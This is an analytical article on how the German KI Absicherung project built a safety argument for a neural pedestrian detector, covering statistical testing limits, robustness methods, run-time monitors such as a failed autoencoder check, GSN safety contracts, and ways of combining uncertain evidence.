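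The project's example target also calls for errors to be spread equally, which is even harder to check. If the 1,000 pedestrians are divided evenly among 20 scenarios, each scenario has 50, and detecting all 50 is still compatible with a miss rate of 6 percent in that scenario. For the whole car, confirming a target through driving alone is impractical. A target like the 10⁻⁸ per hour in the lane-marking study by Shahbeigi and colleagues would require a fleet to drive 300 million hours without a single event. Burton notes that a lower target requires a more exact estimate, so he wants evidence about the causes and distribution of errors to support the error count.

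Video seems to offer a way out, since a camera delivers 25 images a second and 30,000 images take only 20 minutes. But successive frames are not independent. They show the same person in the same coat against the same wall, and a network that misses her in one frame will probably miss her in the next. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. With m frames per person and a correlation ρ between the results for any two of them, n frames are worth about

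n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. If each of 300 pedestrians appears in 100 frames and ρ is 0.5, the 30,000 frames are worth about 590. A test without misses then rules out miss rates above 0.5 percent, not 0.01 percent. Rendered variations have the same problem: the 107 versions of the near miss in Leonberg show a lot about how fog or light affects that encounter, but they are not 107 independent encounters.

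The dependence between frames also affects what a miss rate means for safety. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 2 percent of frames and the car can tolerate two misses in a row but not three. The chance of missing any given three consecutive frames would be 0.02³, or 8 in a million, if the misses were independent, but close to 2 percent if they always came in long runs. Burton's example of an acceptance criterion therefore applies to each pedestrian within the critical range over a sequence of N images. Testers who follow it have to count encounters with pedestrians, and even a large video collection contains far fewer encounters than frames.

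## Evidence from robustness tests, training methods and run-time monitors

No realistic test contains enough encounters with pedestrians to establish a very low miss rate, so a safety argument also needs evidence about why a network fails and what its developers have done about it. The roughly 80 methods in KI Absicherung's toolbox could supply such evidence. Hüger's examples range from training on manipulated images to compressing a network without making it more fragile. By the end of the project, developers were describing their methods in a common catalogue. To use a method from the catalogue as evidence, someone still has to show that it works on a particular detector and say which claim the result supports.

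### Noise, blur and glare

Feifel begins his dissertation by showing how brittle a detector can be. He added "salt and pepper" noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, to a real street image from the CityPersons dataset. A state-of-the-art detector then missed the pedestrian right in front of the car, although a human could still see the person easily.

Hüger requires a robust network to maintain its performance under "reasonable" perturbations. Engineers determine which perturbations are reasonable from the ODD, the data and the sensor specifications. To test robustness, they use a program to add a disturbance of a set strength to labelled images, then compare the network's results before and after. The images do not need relabelling, because noise does not change the pedestrians' positions. With three disturbances at three strengths, 1,000 labelled images yield 9,000 additional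 test images.

The reasoning is much the same for rain, sensor noise and blur, so Valeo wrote it down as a reusable safety case pattern. The partners filled in the pattern three times in the first half of 2022, with tests from Merantix for sun and brightness, Opel for random noise, and neurocat for local motion blur.

Passing a test supports a narrow claim, such as "the detection rate stays above 95 percent for noise up to this strength". The claim's value depends on how realistically the program simulates the disturbance. For instance, an even grey layer over the whole image imitates fog poorly, because real fog hides distant people more than near ones.

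### Training a network to be robust

The partners used the three tests to compare an ordinary network with one trained by AugMix, a method that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had developed outside the project. AugMix adds these steps to training:

1. The software sends a copy of the training image through several short chains of random changes, such as stretching the contrast or reducing the number of tones.
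2. It blends the results with random weights and then blends the mixture with the original: x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·Σ wᵢ·Aᵢ(x). Here x is the original, Aᵢ(x) is the output of chain i, the weights wᵢ add up to one, and m is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. It does this twice, so that the network has to process the original and two variants.
4. It penalises the network for wrong answers and also for giving different answers to the three images.

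The penalty for disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the three predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. The network thus learns to treat images that differ in these ways as the same scene. Hüger says that AugMix improves robustness and generalisation, and that the evaluation used 14 kinds of corruption absent from the training. Testing on unseen corruptions matters because a network trained on one kind of noise may cope only with that kind.

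Nagel describes the comparison between the two networks but gives no figures for brightness, noise or blur, and Hüger's talk has none either. It is therefore not publicly known how much AugMix helped against each disturbance, or whether it made the network worse on clear images.

The second point is important because Valeo's argument about training claims two things for each method: that it makes the network more robust overall, and that its side effects are negligible. The argument covers AugMix, which Volkswagen contributed, and adversarial training from the research institute FZI, in which developers calculate small pixel changes that mislead the network and then train it on the changed images. Suppose an ordinary detector finds 90 percent of pedestrians in clear images and 60 percent in noisy ones, while the robust version finds 88 and 78 percent. If a share f of all pedestrians appears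 in noisy images, the robust version finds more people overall only if

18·f > 2·(1 − f), so f > 10 percent.

In a city where noise affects 3 percent of them, the robust network would miss more people in total. So whether a side effect is negligible depends on how often each condition occurs, which the data team also found hard to establish.

Comparing performance with and without the disturbance can also mislead. A detector that finds 50 percent of pedestrians in clear images and 49 percent in noisy ones is very robust by this measure, but it misses too many pedestrians to be useful. The safety argument needs a minimum detection rate as well as a maximum drop.

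Nagel does give numbers for another training method, weight fusion. Valeo trained the same network four times and averaged the weights of two versions at a time, using w = α·w₁ + (1 − α)·w₂. An even mixture performed badly because the fused network missed much more. But with α at 0.15, the average score for labelling pixels rose by more than 1 percent on the American BDD100K images and by 0.5 percent on Cityscapes, a set of mostly German street scenes. The gain was largest for classes that cover few pixels, such as people. Running both networks and averaging their outputs gave a similar score but took twice the computing time.

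An improvement of this size is hard to distinguish from chance when developers compare only two networks. Averaging over six pairs of networks reduced this problem in the weight-fusion experiment, but the AugMix comparison used only one AugMix network and one ordinary network. Valeo noted that benchmarks usually report a single score, so an apparent benefit may be an outlier.

The obvious remedy is to train each version several times, but this takes much more computation. Valeo tried a shortcut in which it abruptly raised the learning rate at the end of training and lowered it again, so that the network would settle into a different solution. In the first experiments, the resulting networks varied less than networks trained from scratch. In later experiments, no setting reproduced the mean, the variance and the diversity of errors together. Developers who want to show that a method works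 therefore still have to repeat the full training.

### A filter against adversarial patterns

One of the project's requirements concerned known adversarial attacks, in which someone calculates faint pixel changes that mislead a network. Hüger presented a defence that Kapoor and colleagues had proposed in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples* (2020). The defence uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, ranging from coarse (such as the change from bright sky to dark road) to fine (such as the texture of a jacket). An attack is invisible to people but leaves strong traces in particular frequencies. Averaged over 2,975 images, these traces were similar for four attacks and did not depend on what the images showed.

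The defence converts each camera image into frequencies, multiplies them by a filter calculated in advance, converts the result back and passes it to the network. In its standard form, a Wiener filter multiplies each frequency f by

G(f) = S(f) / (S(f) + N(f)),

where S is the usual power of clean images at that frequency and N the power of the disturbance. Where the image is nine times as strong as the attack, the filter keeps 90 percent. Where the attack is four times as strong as the image, it keeps 20 percent.

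Developers can put such a filter in front of a finished network without retraining it. But the filter also weakens real detail, and a distant pedestrian only 30 pixels tall consists largely of fine detail. Hüger gives no success rates, so it is unclear how many attacks the filter stops and how much it impairs detection on clean images. An attacker who knows the filter could also target the frequencies it lets through. SOTIF excludes deliberate attacks, so the safety argument mainly concerns misleading patterns that occur by chance, perhaps on clothing. Such a pattern is visible and confined to one part of the image, so a filter built against faint changes across the whole image may not help.

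### Finding out why a detector fails

Robustness tests reveal only weaknesses that someone thought to test for. In 2022, project members described a visual analytics tool for finding weaknesses they miss. It tabulates the test results, including each pedestrian's size, position and detection score, and image properties such as brightness. A user can plot any of these against each other, draw a box around suspicious points and view the corresponding images.

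In their example, the project members plotted each pedestrian's size in the image against the network's IoU for that pedestrian. Larger pedestrians generally scored better, but some large ones scored poorly. When the analyst selected these, the tool showed that some of those counted as pedestrians were riding bicycles.

This suggests that the network is bad at detecting cyclists, but there are other possible explanations. The training data may contain too few cyclists, or the labels and the network may differ on whether the bicycle counts as part of the person. More images would help only with the first problem. Chance can also produce suspicious groups. An analyst who checks 100 groups at the usual 5 percent significance level should expect about five false alarms, so the hypothesis needs a test on new images. The tool can support a claim that the developers searched for weaknesses systematically,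 and it gives them something specific to fix.

Heatmaps, another way to examine errors, highlight the pixels that contributed most to a result. A detector that recognises people by the zebra crossing under their feet would produce a heatmap with bright stripes. The engineering company umlaut worked on making heatmaps fast enough to detect anomalies while the car is driving, and on a heatmap-based measure for checking networks beforehand. Valeo designed an argument based on the share of a heatmap that lies outside the pedestrian's bounding box.

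Feifel objects to explaining a detector only after training and builds his so that people can interpret its reasoning from the start. His "concept-based" detector uses body parts as its concepts. Training pulls the internal representations of the same body part together and pushes those of different parts apart. Each part has a reference vector, and the detector recognises a leg when the representation at a point in the image resembles the vector for legs. A developer investigating a missed pedestrian can see, for instance, that the network recognised the legs but not the head.

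The dissertation uses "assurance metrics" to turn this structure into evidence. These metrics quantify the safety impact of interpretability and help to support the claim that the detector responds to people rather than to their surroundings. But a vector labelled "leg" may also respond to bollards, so developers still have to test what it responds to. Feifel reports state-of-the-art performance and a successful transfer to real streets after training with labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones. This goes further than Valeo's work on the domain gap, though Feifel's method also needs real images for training.

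### When to rely on a confidence score

Even a carefully tested network will encounter unfamiliar scenes, so it would help if it could signal when its detections are uncertain. Its ordinary confidence score is a poor guide because it can be high even for kinds of objects that were not in the training data. Monte Carlo dropout is one way to get a better estimate of uncertainty.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend too much on any of them. Developers normally turn it off once training is finished. With Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same image through the network several times, and each time a different selection of units is off. The average of the answers is the prediction, and their spread indicates the uncertainty. Two invented cases show why the spread is useful:

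| | Probability of a pedestrian in five runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred shape in fog | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Person in a carnival costume | 0.95, 0.90, 0.50, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

In the fog, all versions of the network make similarly uncertain predictions because the image is ambiguous, and more training would hardly help. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. For the costume, their predictions differ because the network has learned too little about such figures. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more training images could reduce.

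Monte Carlo dropout takes more computing time because it runs the network several times on each image. If one run takes 20 ms, five take 100 ms, while the project's detector had to process each image within 40 ms. Valeo compared dropout with the network's ordinary score after calibration, found that the difference was usually small, and chose the calibrated score, which needs less computation. The project members writing in 2022 were more favourable to dropout, which they said usually outperforms calibration alone with an acceptable amount of extra computation. Neither Valeo nor the project members give figures that would show whether dropout is worth the extra computing time for pedestrian detection.

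Calibration means adjusting the scores so that answers given with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. Valeo used temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores zₖ by a constant T before converting them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

With two classes and raw scores of 4 and 1, the confidence is 95 percent for T = 1 and 82 percent for T = 2. Calibration lowers the network's confidence but doesn't change its answers, because the ranking of the classes stays the same. Valeo chose T by trying values on its validation data and reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 1.9 to 1.1 (presumably percentage points).

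That average covers all pixels, and most of them show things like road, sky and buildings. If people make up 1 percent of the pixels, a 30-point gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy on those pixels adds at most about 0.3 points to the average. So the network could be badly calibrated for pedestrians even if it is well calibrated overall. A temperature chosen on familiar images may also be wrong in snow.

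Valeo concluded that an argument based on confidence must show both that the scores are reliable and that the rest of the car uses them safely. Good calibration does not ensure safe use. For example, if the tracking software discards every detection with a confidence below 70 percent, the car will ignore a detection with a perfectly calibrated score of 60 percent, even though a person is probably there. Engineers address safe use through ordinary systems engineering, tracing an error through the architecture to its effect on the brakes.

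One of Valeo's own methods relies on the confidence scores. It aligns the results from earlier video frames with the current frame and combines them, giving preference to areas of high confidence. Nagel says this makes the output much more robust to sudden disturbances, but gives no figures. If a disturbance makes the network confidently wrong, the method may keep the wrong answer.

### Bosch's autoencoder as a run-time monitor

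A separate monitor can check whether the car is still in conditions the network was trained for. Some conditions are easy to check, since a map shows whether the car is in a city and a rain sensor detects rain. For the rest, the project hoped to use a variational autoencoder developed by Bosch.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and then approximately reconstructs the image from them. In the variational form, these numbers are means and variances, and training keeps the distributions they describe close to a simple standard one. The monitor is based on the idea that an autoencoder trained on familiar scenes will reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. A large reconstruction error would then be a sign that the car should not rely on its pedestrian detector.

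As a trial run for the whole approach, the team had already drawn a GSN argument that used the autoencoder as evidence. In the second half of 2020, Valeo tested whether the autoencoder worked. It trained the autoencoder on dawn scenes from the rendered Synthia dataset, then compared the reconstruction errors for other dawn scenes with those for rain, light rain, autumn and winter nights.

The errors overlapped too much to tell which condition an image came from. Valeo tried two other measures from the autoencoder's training, then several measures of how far an image's compressed description lay from those of known images. None separated dawn from the other conditions.

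Valeo also trained a segmentation network on the same dawn scenes and checked whether its mistakes coincided with high reconstruction errors. Across about 50 images it found no connection, although the segmentation was unusable in the unfamiliar conditions, so the monitor would have failed when it was needed. Valeo concluded that it could not confirm that the autoencoder was effective for its intended purpose, which left that branch of the argument without support. The team kept using the diagram, but as an example for studying sources of uncertainty in an argument.

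This is one of the project's most useful results, because the reasoning in the diagram was plausible and, without the experiment, the autoencoder might have been included in the safety argument as a safeguard. The test covered one design on one rendered dataset, so it does not show that all such monitors fail.

Valeo's own variant did better. The company added a second output to a segmentation network trained on dawn scenes and trained this output to reconstruct the image, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Reconstruction quality, measured as a signal-to-noise ratio, was mostly between 18 and 22 decibels for dawn and between 13 and 20 for other conditions. These ranges overlapped for single images, but averaging over 50 consecutive images completely separated dawn from the other conditions.

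At Synthia's five images per second, 50 images take ten seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 139 m. That delay is short enough to notice nightfall but too long to catch a sudden burst of spray. Valeo expected a higher frame rate to shorten the delay, but it may help less than expected because images taken a few hundredths of a second apart are nearly identical, and averaging them removes little of the variation. A production network would also have trained on many conditions, which makes an unfamiliar one harder to spot than it is for a network trained only on dawn images.

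Gauerhof, whose safety requirements the project had borrowed in 2020, also recommends an anomaly monitor in her dissertation. It checks the network's own behaviour and is meant to supplement improvements to the training data when an input is very different from the training examples.

Comparing the camera with another sensor avoids some of these problems, and the example contract from 2022 relied on such a comparison. But Valeo's program for finding scenes where a camera network and a LiDAR network disagree compared only cars, because the LiDAR network had not learned to detect pedestrians. Its results therefore do not show how many missed pedestrians such a check would catch. Valeo also designed a fallback in which the camera covers the part of a LiDAR's view blocked by snow or spray. The design assumed that the camera was working perfectly.

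### Networks with deliberate defects

The autoencoder test showed whether one method would detect a problem, and the same question applies to all 80 methods. The project plan included a systematic test, in which the partners would train networks with known defects and check which methods found them. One network would be trained only on daytime images. For another, every pedestrian in the training data would wear yellow and nothing else would be yellow, so the network might learn to detect the colour instead of the person.

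Software engineers do something similar when they insert errors into a program to see whether their tests catch them. The yellow-clothing defect would be a particularly good trial. The network would score very well on an ordinary test with pedestrians in yellow, but a test that changes the colours should expose the defect. A heatmap might highlight the clothing, but it would do the same for a sound network that recognises people partly by their torsos. Developers could use the resulting table of which methods detect which defects to choose a combination that misses few of them.

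The partners apparently did not carry out this plan in full. Nagel's account of Valeo's work on effectiveness includes no network trained on yellow clothing, and Gimm and Schicktanz's summary of the work package does not mention defective networks. The autoencoder test came closest, since a segmentation network trained only on dawn images has much the same defect as one trained only on daylight images. After that test, Valeo found that examining methods one by one took too much effort, so it turned to benchmarks and then to the problem of luck in training. In the work on the test strategy, the partners also considered which kinds of defect a method could detect in principle. This is useful for planning, but the autoencoder would have passed an assessment based only on what it could detect in principle.

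### Results on real driving data

Little public evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows whether the gains in robustness persist and the monitors work in real traffic. *Enhancing Trust in AI Systems through Adaptive Image Quality Compensation* (2025), a contribution to a conference in Potsdam, still describes such systems' output as heavily dependent on image quality, with accurate predictions hardly feasible if an image is very noisy or too dark. Feifel's example of the missed pedestrian uses a real photograph, but the noise is artificial and one image does not show how often such misses occur.

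Work on monitors continued in SafeWahr, a German project that ran from June 2021 to September 2024. STTech's *Verbundvorhaben SafeWahr* (2025), a partner's final report, says the project aimed to release production vehicles safely and operate them reliably by continuously monitoring what they perceive in real time. TU Clausthal's *Successful Completion of the SafeWahr Project* lists a publication on detecting unfamiliar content with autoencoders, so researchers kept studying the idea after Valeo's negative result. To use such a monitor as evidence, a manufacturer would have to repeat Valeo's test on real recordings, with a detector trained for its whole ODD, and measure how many dangerous misses the monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm.

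## Putting the evidence into one safety argument

A detector may find 91 percent of the pedestrians in a test on noisy images. That figure becomes evidence once someone has linked it to a claim, such as "the detector copes with the camera's noise", set the required detection rate in advance, and checked that the images are suitable for testing the claim. The tested network must also be the version that will run in the car, since retraining can change its weaknesses.

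In KI Absicherung, the people who could run such a test were mostly machine learning developers, while safety engineers knew which claims the argument needed. The consortium brought the two groups together in evidence workstreams.

### How a workstream produces evidence

In September 2021, Hüger showed three people working on each method: its developer, a "safety buddy" and a "test buddy". Together they produced a metric, a test strategy and a "mini-GSN", a small piece of the argument tree. The procedure that project members published in 2022 has a fourth role, for data:

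| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Method developer | implements a measure against a weakness, states what data it needs and defines metrics for its effect |
| Data engineer | builds and manages the dataset and estimates how well it covers the operating conditions |
| Test engineer | specifies the tests, including the images and metrics they require |
| Safety engineer | checks that the measure and the test results are valid, and turns them into evidence |

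The procedure runs as follows:

1. Method developers and safety engineers keep a catalogue of measures and rank them for each known weakness.
2. They select the most promising measures, and the test engineer designs a test of whether these work.
3. The method developer and the safety engineer agree on metrics that reflect safety. The data engineer checks whether the data allow a statistically significant result.
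4. The method developers implement the measures and run the tests, and the team compares the results.
5. If a measure is effective enough, it goes into the system, and the safety engineer uses its test results in the assurance case.
6. If it is not, the team combines or tunes measures and tests again, or picks new ones from the catalogue. It can also return to the requirements or the system architecture, for instance to add a component that makes up for the remaining weakness.

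Designing the test before implementing the measure makes it harder for developers to choose a test that favours it. But the developers still test their own methods, so the independence of the testing depends on the test specification and the safety engineer's check.

The loop in step 6 also makes it more likely that an ineffective measure will pass by chance. If a team tries ten measures that do nothing, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The published procedure includes no final test on new images.

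The safety buddy was a safety engineer who drafted the argument for someone else's method. Nagel describes how Valeo did this for the Meta LRP method in late 2020. Its engineers talked to the developers, drew a GSN diagram with suitable strategies, presented it at a workshop and revised it with the participants. Later, as safety buddy for the workstream on brittleness, Valeo also selected which methods to examine. In the project's last six months, Valeo held four more workshops with the developers of those methods to work out what each method contributed to safety.

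Drafting the argument early shows which experiments are missing, but it is risky because a finished diagram looks convincing even when its evidence boxes are empty. For example, Bosch's autoencoder had a plausible diagram before Valeo found that the monitor did not work.

### From three proofs to reusable patterns

The partners originally planned, when the work package on the detector's safety argument started in March 2020, to prove separately that the specification was adequate, that the data were sufficient, and that the network implemented the function correctly and performed well enough. This is close to how engineers argue that ordinary software is safe.

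To test the approach, the team chose a single error, in which pixels outside a pedestrian's bounding box cause the network to misclassify the pedestrian. It then followed one strategy at each level of the argument, from the overall safety goal down to a metric that would detect this error. Valeo divided the implementation proof into four goals and concentrated on showing that a heatmap-based metric was suitable.

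Valeo could not test every possible image, so it used equivalence classes and mathematical induction to reduce the number of cases. An equivalence class groups inputs that the software should treat alike, so one test can stand for all of them. Induction means proving a statement for a first case and then showing that it carries over from each case to the next. Both methods are standard for conventional programs, but they need extra justification for a neural network because two images that look equivalent to a person may produce different outputs.

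The partners began holding workshops on single methods in June 2020. After three review meetings in early 2021, they replaced these workshops with the workstreams. They also dropped the three proofs as the main focus because they had found them less promising than expected.

Nagel does not say exactly why, but brittleness suggests a reason. To argue that a detector copes with noise, a team has to specify how much noise to expect, obtain suitable noisy images and show that the trained network performs well on them. The original plan would have split this one claim among three proofs, while a workstream covers all of it.

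The partners stopped work on the implementation proof and moved the staff time to other tasks. They continued work on data, which the other arguments needed. From then on, one group of activities, "Creating Things", produced pieces of the argument, and another, "Putting Things Together", joined them. A third, "Expert Knowledge", reviewed the data requirements, safety requirements and their metrics in every GSN diagram and sent comments to whoever had drawn it.

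The idea of safety case patterns dates from the second half of 2020. A pattern is a template that contains a claim with blanks, such as "network N is robust against disturbance D up to strength S", and the reasoning and types of evidence needed to support it. The partners filled in the robustness pattern for three disturbances, which helped them improve the pattern. They also filled in the dataset patterns for fidelity and representativity. Nagel mentions no completed example for accurateness, although faulty labels had caused the project much trouble.

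Reviewers can examine the reasoning in a pattern once rather than for every safety argument, but a mistake in the pattern reappears in every argument that uses it. For instance, the robustness pattern relies on altering clean images, which suits random noise better than low sun, with its long shadows and silhouettes.

### One branch, from the safety goal to a test report

The table follows one branch of the argument from top to bottom. The sequence of steps is based on Nagel's account of the final structure and the robustness pattern. The exact wording, the assumptions and the evidence on realistic noise are illustrative.

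| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| **Safety goal** | The car does not hit a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h. |
| Context | The car is driving at an urban junction. |
| Assumption | The camera is clean and correctly mounted. |
| Strategy | Prevent every unsafe control action that could lead to the hazard. |
| **Goal** | The controller brakes whenever a pedestrian is in the critical zone. |
| Strategy | Follow the chain of effects from the detector through the perception system to the controller. |
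| **Goal** | The detector's output avoids every loss scenario that could make the perception system malfunction. |
| Strategy | Deal with the loss scenarios one at a time. |
| **Goal** | The detector finds pedestrians despite foreseeable disturbances (a machine learning safety requirement). |
| Safety contract | Guarantee: the network is robust against the listed disturbances. Assumption: disturbances on the road are no stronger than those in the tests. |
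| Strategy | Deal with brightness, random noise and motion blur separately. |
| **Goal** | The network is robust against random noise. |
| Strategy | Compare its performance on clean images and on the same images with added noise. |
| **Goal** | The added noise resembles that of the real camera. |
| Evidence | measurements of the camera's noise |
| **Goal** | The test images are suitable for this purpose. |
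| Evidence | the completed dataset patterns |
| **Goal** | The detection rate stays above the limit at every tested strength. |
| Evidence | the report from Opel's test on distorted images |

Opel's report supports only the last goal directly. If the added noise is unrealistic, the branch fails even if the detector passes the test.

The upper half of the branch comes from the safety engineers, who started with the accident, and the lower half comes from the machine learning developers, who started with brittleness. The two halves meet at the loss scenario, which includes both a safety concern and a requirement. Fulfilling the requirement is also supposed to mitigate the concern.

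This holds only in a limited sense. Passing the noise test shows that a detector's brittleness does no harm under this kind of noise, up to the strength tested. The detector may still fail when a raindrop distorts part of the image, so the test does not justify treating brittleness as a whole as resolved.

A similar gap can exist between a requirement and its tests. The requirement on foreseeable disturbances also covers strong rain and dirt on the sensor, but the three tests in the brittleness workstream reproduced neither. If this branch had no other evidence, its contract would have to guarantee less than the full requirement.

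### Safety contracts as attachment points

Valeo used safety contracts to connect the pieces, most of which came from the workstreams. Each contract marks a place where a separate GSN diagram attaches to the main one, and the separate diagram has to justify the contract's guarantee. Valeo also collected the diagrams in a common repository, and the partners identified an attachment point for each piece they wanted to include. An overview of the part of the argument about the AI component uses colours to show where the different workstreams attach.

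Contracts make it easier to replace one part of the safety argument. If a team finds a better way to train against noise, it can rewrite the robustness argument and leave the rest unchanged, as long as the guarantee and its assumptions stay the same.

But the assumptions need as much attention as the guarantees. For example, the robustness team might test camera noise up to the level expected at dusk, while another team extends the operating conditions to unlit streets at night. Each team's argument may be correct on its own, but there is no evidence for the noisiest images the car will encounter. Someone therefore has to compare the contracts with each other whenever the operating conditions change.

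Contracts can also hide shared evidence. If two branches rely on the same rendered images, a reviewer has to open the attached diagrams to notice, which makes hiding the details less convenient.

### What the partners left out

The partners had drawn an argument around Meta LRP but left it out because no experiment had shown that the idea would work in practice. LRP normally stands for layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each pixel contributed to the network's output.

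They also left out the first worked example, about pixels outside the bounding box, although they had found a suitable place to attach it. The example was very simplified and specific, concerned a monitor instead of the pedestrian detector, and belonged to one of the three proofs that the partners had since abandoned.

These were good reasons, and leaving out a finished diagram because it lacked an experiment suggests the team took evidence seriously. But the exclusions may have had a drawback, because both pieces apparently depended on heatmaps, which are among the few tools for finding out whether a network recognises pedestrians for the wrong reasons. The safety concern behind an argument remains when the argument is removed, so another branch had to cover that concern or the final case had to list it as unresolved. Nagel does not say which happened.

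### What outsiders can check

The consortium agreement defined several levels of confidentiality. The partners grouped the project's 147 results into packages and decided who would receive each one. Nagel explains that the aim was to protect the companies' interests while letting outsiders use some of the work.

Scientific papers, slides and several partners' final reports are public. Valeo's report is especially informative because it describes the structure of the argument, includes overview diagrams and records what failed. At the closing event in June 2022, the partners showed industry experts posters of the overall argument, but they do not appear to have published the complete argument tree with all its contracts and test reports.

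Some of the final reports reached the open repository of TIB, the German national library of science and technology in Hanover, years after they were written. *KI-Absicherung partnerspezifischer Abschlussbericht* (2022), the University of Wuppertal's report by Gottschalk, Bracke and colleagues, was added in March 2026. *Individueller Abschlussbericht der Intel Deutschland GmbH im Verbundprojekt KI Absicherung* (2023), by Grau, Günther and Hagn, followed in April. Readers may download umlaut's final report for their own use but may not pass it on.

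An outsider can therefore judge the method but not the finished argument. They can assess whether loss scenarios are a sensible link between accidents and weaknesses, or whether comparing clean and noisy images is a fair test of robustness. But without the full tree, they can't check whether every goal ends in evidence, whether the detectors reached their limits, or whether the assumptions in one contract contradict those in another. An assessor would have to answer these questions before approving a car. The project had not promised a complete proof for an actual detector, but this gap limits what others can conclude from its work.

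### The claim of an industry consensus

From early on, the partners wanted an industry consensus on the assurance of AI modules (Fraunhofer IAIS, 2020), as well as a worked example. In June 2022, Fraunhofer IAIS announced that the project had, at its core, "created an industry consensus" on a method for building safety arguments from evidence. An article by Blank, Hüger and colleagues from the same year still describes this consensus as a goal. The official aim quoted by umlaut was more modest. It was to support a consensus on a test strategy for AI by talking to standards bodies and certifiers.

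The claim has real support. Four carmakers and five suppliers took part, including direct competitors, and their engineers also co-wrote papers on the method. Mock wrote the 2021 paper on the overall approach with colleagues from Volkswagen, Bosch and BMW, and Blank and colleagues come from much the same group of companies. A successor project described in Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* again uses pedestrian detection to develop a safety argument, so interest in the approach continued after the funding ended.

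But the partners represent only part of the industry. Two of the four carmakers, Volkswagen and Audi, belong to the same group, and Mercedes-Benz is not on the list of partners. The list also includes no approval authority or certification body, although the method is supposed to convince such organisations. Signing a research paper also commits a company to very little. Hüger's slides carry a notice that their results and opinions are not necessarily those of Volkswagen, the company that led the project.

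The evidence suggests only that engineers from a large part of the German car industry agreed on how to structure a safety argument for machine-learned pedestrian detection. They published example targets for a detector but no common limit on how many pedestrians it may miss, so two companies could follow the same method and still disagree about whether the same detector is safe enough.

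## How confident the combined argument allows anyone to be

Each piece of evidence in the project's argument leaves some doubt. The noise in Opel's test may differ from a real camera's, or the network may have passed by luck. Suppose the safety goal depends on ten claims, and the engineers are 95 percent sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the engineers can be about 60 percent sure that all ten claims are true (0.95¹⁰). If all the doubts have the same cause, the figure stays at 95 percent, and if no two claims are ever wrong together, it drops to 50 percent.

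Confidence here means how sure a team is about a detector's performance, which is different from the detection rate. A team may be 90 percent sure that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000.

Nagel reports that in the first half of 2021, Valeo and its partners sorted the sources of uncertainty in a safety argument and compared Bayesian belief networks with Dempster-Shafer theory as ways to calculate how doubts about the evidence affect the safety goal.

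### Bayesian belief networks

A Bayesian belief network (no relation to a neural network) is a diagram of statements that may be true or false. Arrows show which statements depend on which, and a table for each statement gives its probability in every combination of the statements it depends on. When a test result comes in, software updates the other probabilities with Bayes' theorem:

P(robust | pass) = P(pass | robust) · P(robust) / P(pass).

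In an invented example, engineers give a detector a 50 percent chance of being robust against noise before they test it. A robust detector passes a noise test 95 percent of the time. A fragile one passes 10 percent of the time if the added noise is realistic and 95 percent of the time if it is not. The engineers are 80 percent sure it is. A fragile detector therefore passes 27 percent of the time overall, and one pass raises the probability of robustness from 50 to 78 percent.

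Now the detector passes a second test, which uses the same software to add the noise. The probability rises to 93 percent if the engineers treat the two tests as unrelated, but only to 83 percent if their diagram shows both tests depending on a single statement, "the noise is realistic", because unrealistic noise would make both tests worthless.

This ability to represent shared causes is the main strength of Bayesian networks, but they require someone to supply many probabilities. A claim that depends on five yes-or-no statements needs a table with 32 entries, and a safety team has no data for most of them.

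### Dempster-Shafer theory

A single probability can hide how little someone knows. An engineer may give a claim 50 percent because half the tests failed, or because nobody has run any. Dempster-Shafer theory separates these cases by letting the engineer leave part of the probability uncommitted. For a claim that is either true or false, the engineer divides a total of 1 into three "masses":

m(true) + m(false) + m(either) = 1.

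Belief in the claim is m(true), the part the evidence directly supports. Plausibility is m(true) + m(either), the part the evidence does not contradict. If half the tests failed, belief and plausibility may both be 0.5. Without any tests, belief is 0 and plausibility is 1. Valeo considered the theory well suited to learned functions because the difference between the two values directly shows the uncertainty.

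Dempster's rule combines two independent items of evidence. It multiplies each mass of the first item by each mass of the second and assigns the product to whatever the two have in common. Suppose one item supports a claim with mass 0.8 and another with 0.7, and the rest is uncommitted:

| | Second item: true (0.7) | Second item: either (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| **First item: true (0.8)** | true: 0.56 | true: 0.24 |
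| **First item: either (0.2)** | true: 0.14 | either: 0.06 |

Three of the products support the claim, so the combined belief is 0.94. Only 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.06 remains uncommitted.

The multiplication is justified only if the items are independent. If both are tests on the same rendered images, they may be wrong for the same reason. In the extreme case the second test adds nothing, so the belief stays at 0.8 and the remaining doubt is 20 percent, more than three times what the rule gives.

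When two items contradict each other, some products fall on "true and false", which is impossible. Dempster's rule discards these products, adds them up as K, and divides the remaining products by 1 − K. If the second item has its mass of 0.7 on "false" instead, K is 0.8 · 0.7 = 0.56. After rounding, the result is 0.55 for true, 0.32 for false and 0.14 uncommitted. Less of the mass is uncommitted than in either item alone, despite the sharp disagreement. Yager's rule, one of several alternatives, counts the conflict as uncertainty, which gives 0.24 for true, 0.14 for false and 0.62 uncommitted. This result is more sensible for a safety team, but it is better still to find out why one of the tests failed.

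### From expert ratings to a verdict

Valeo turned the theory into a three-step procedure. First, experts rate the lower goals of the argument, and their ratings become masses. The team then combines these into masses for the top goal. Finally, it translates the result into plain terms, stating whether to accept or reject the claim that the detector meets the goal and how certain that verdict is.

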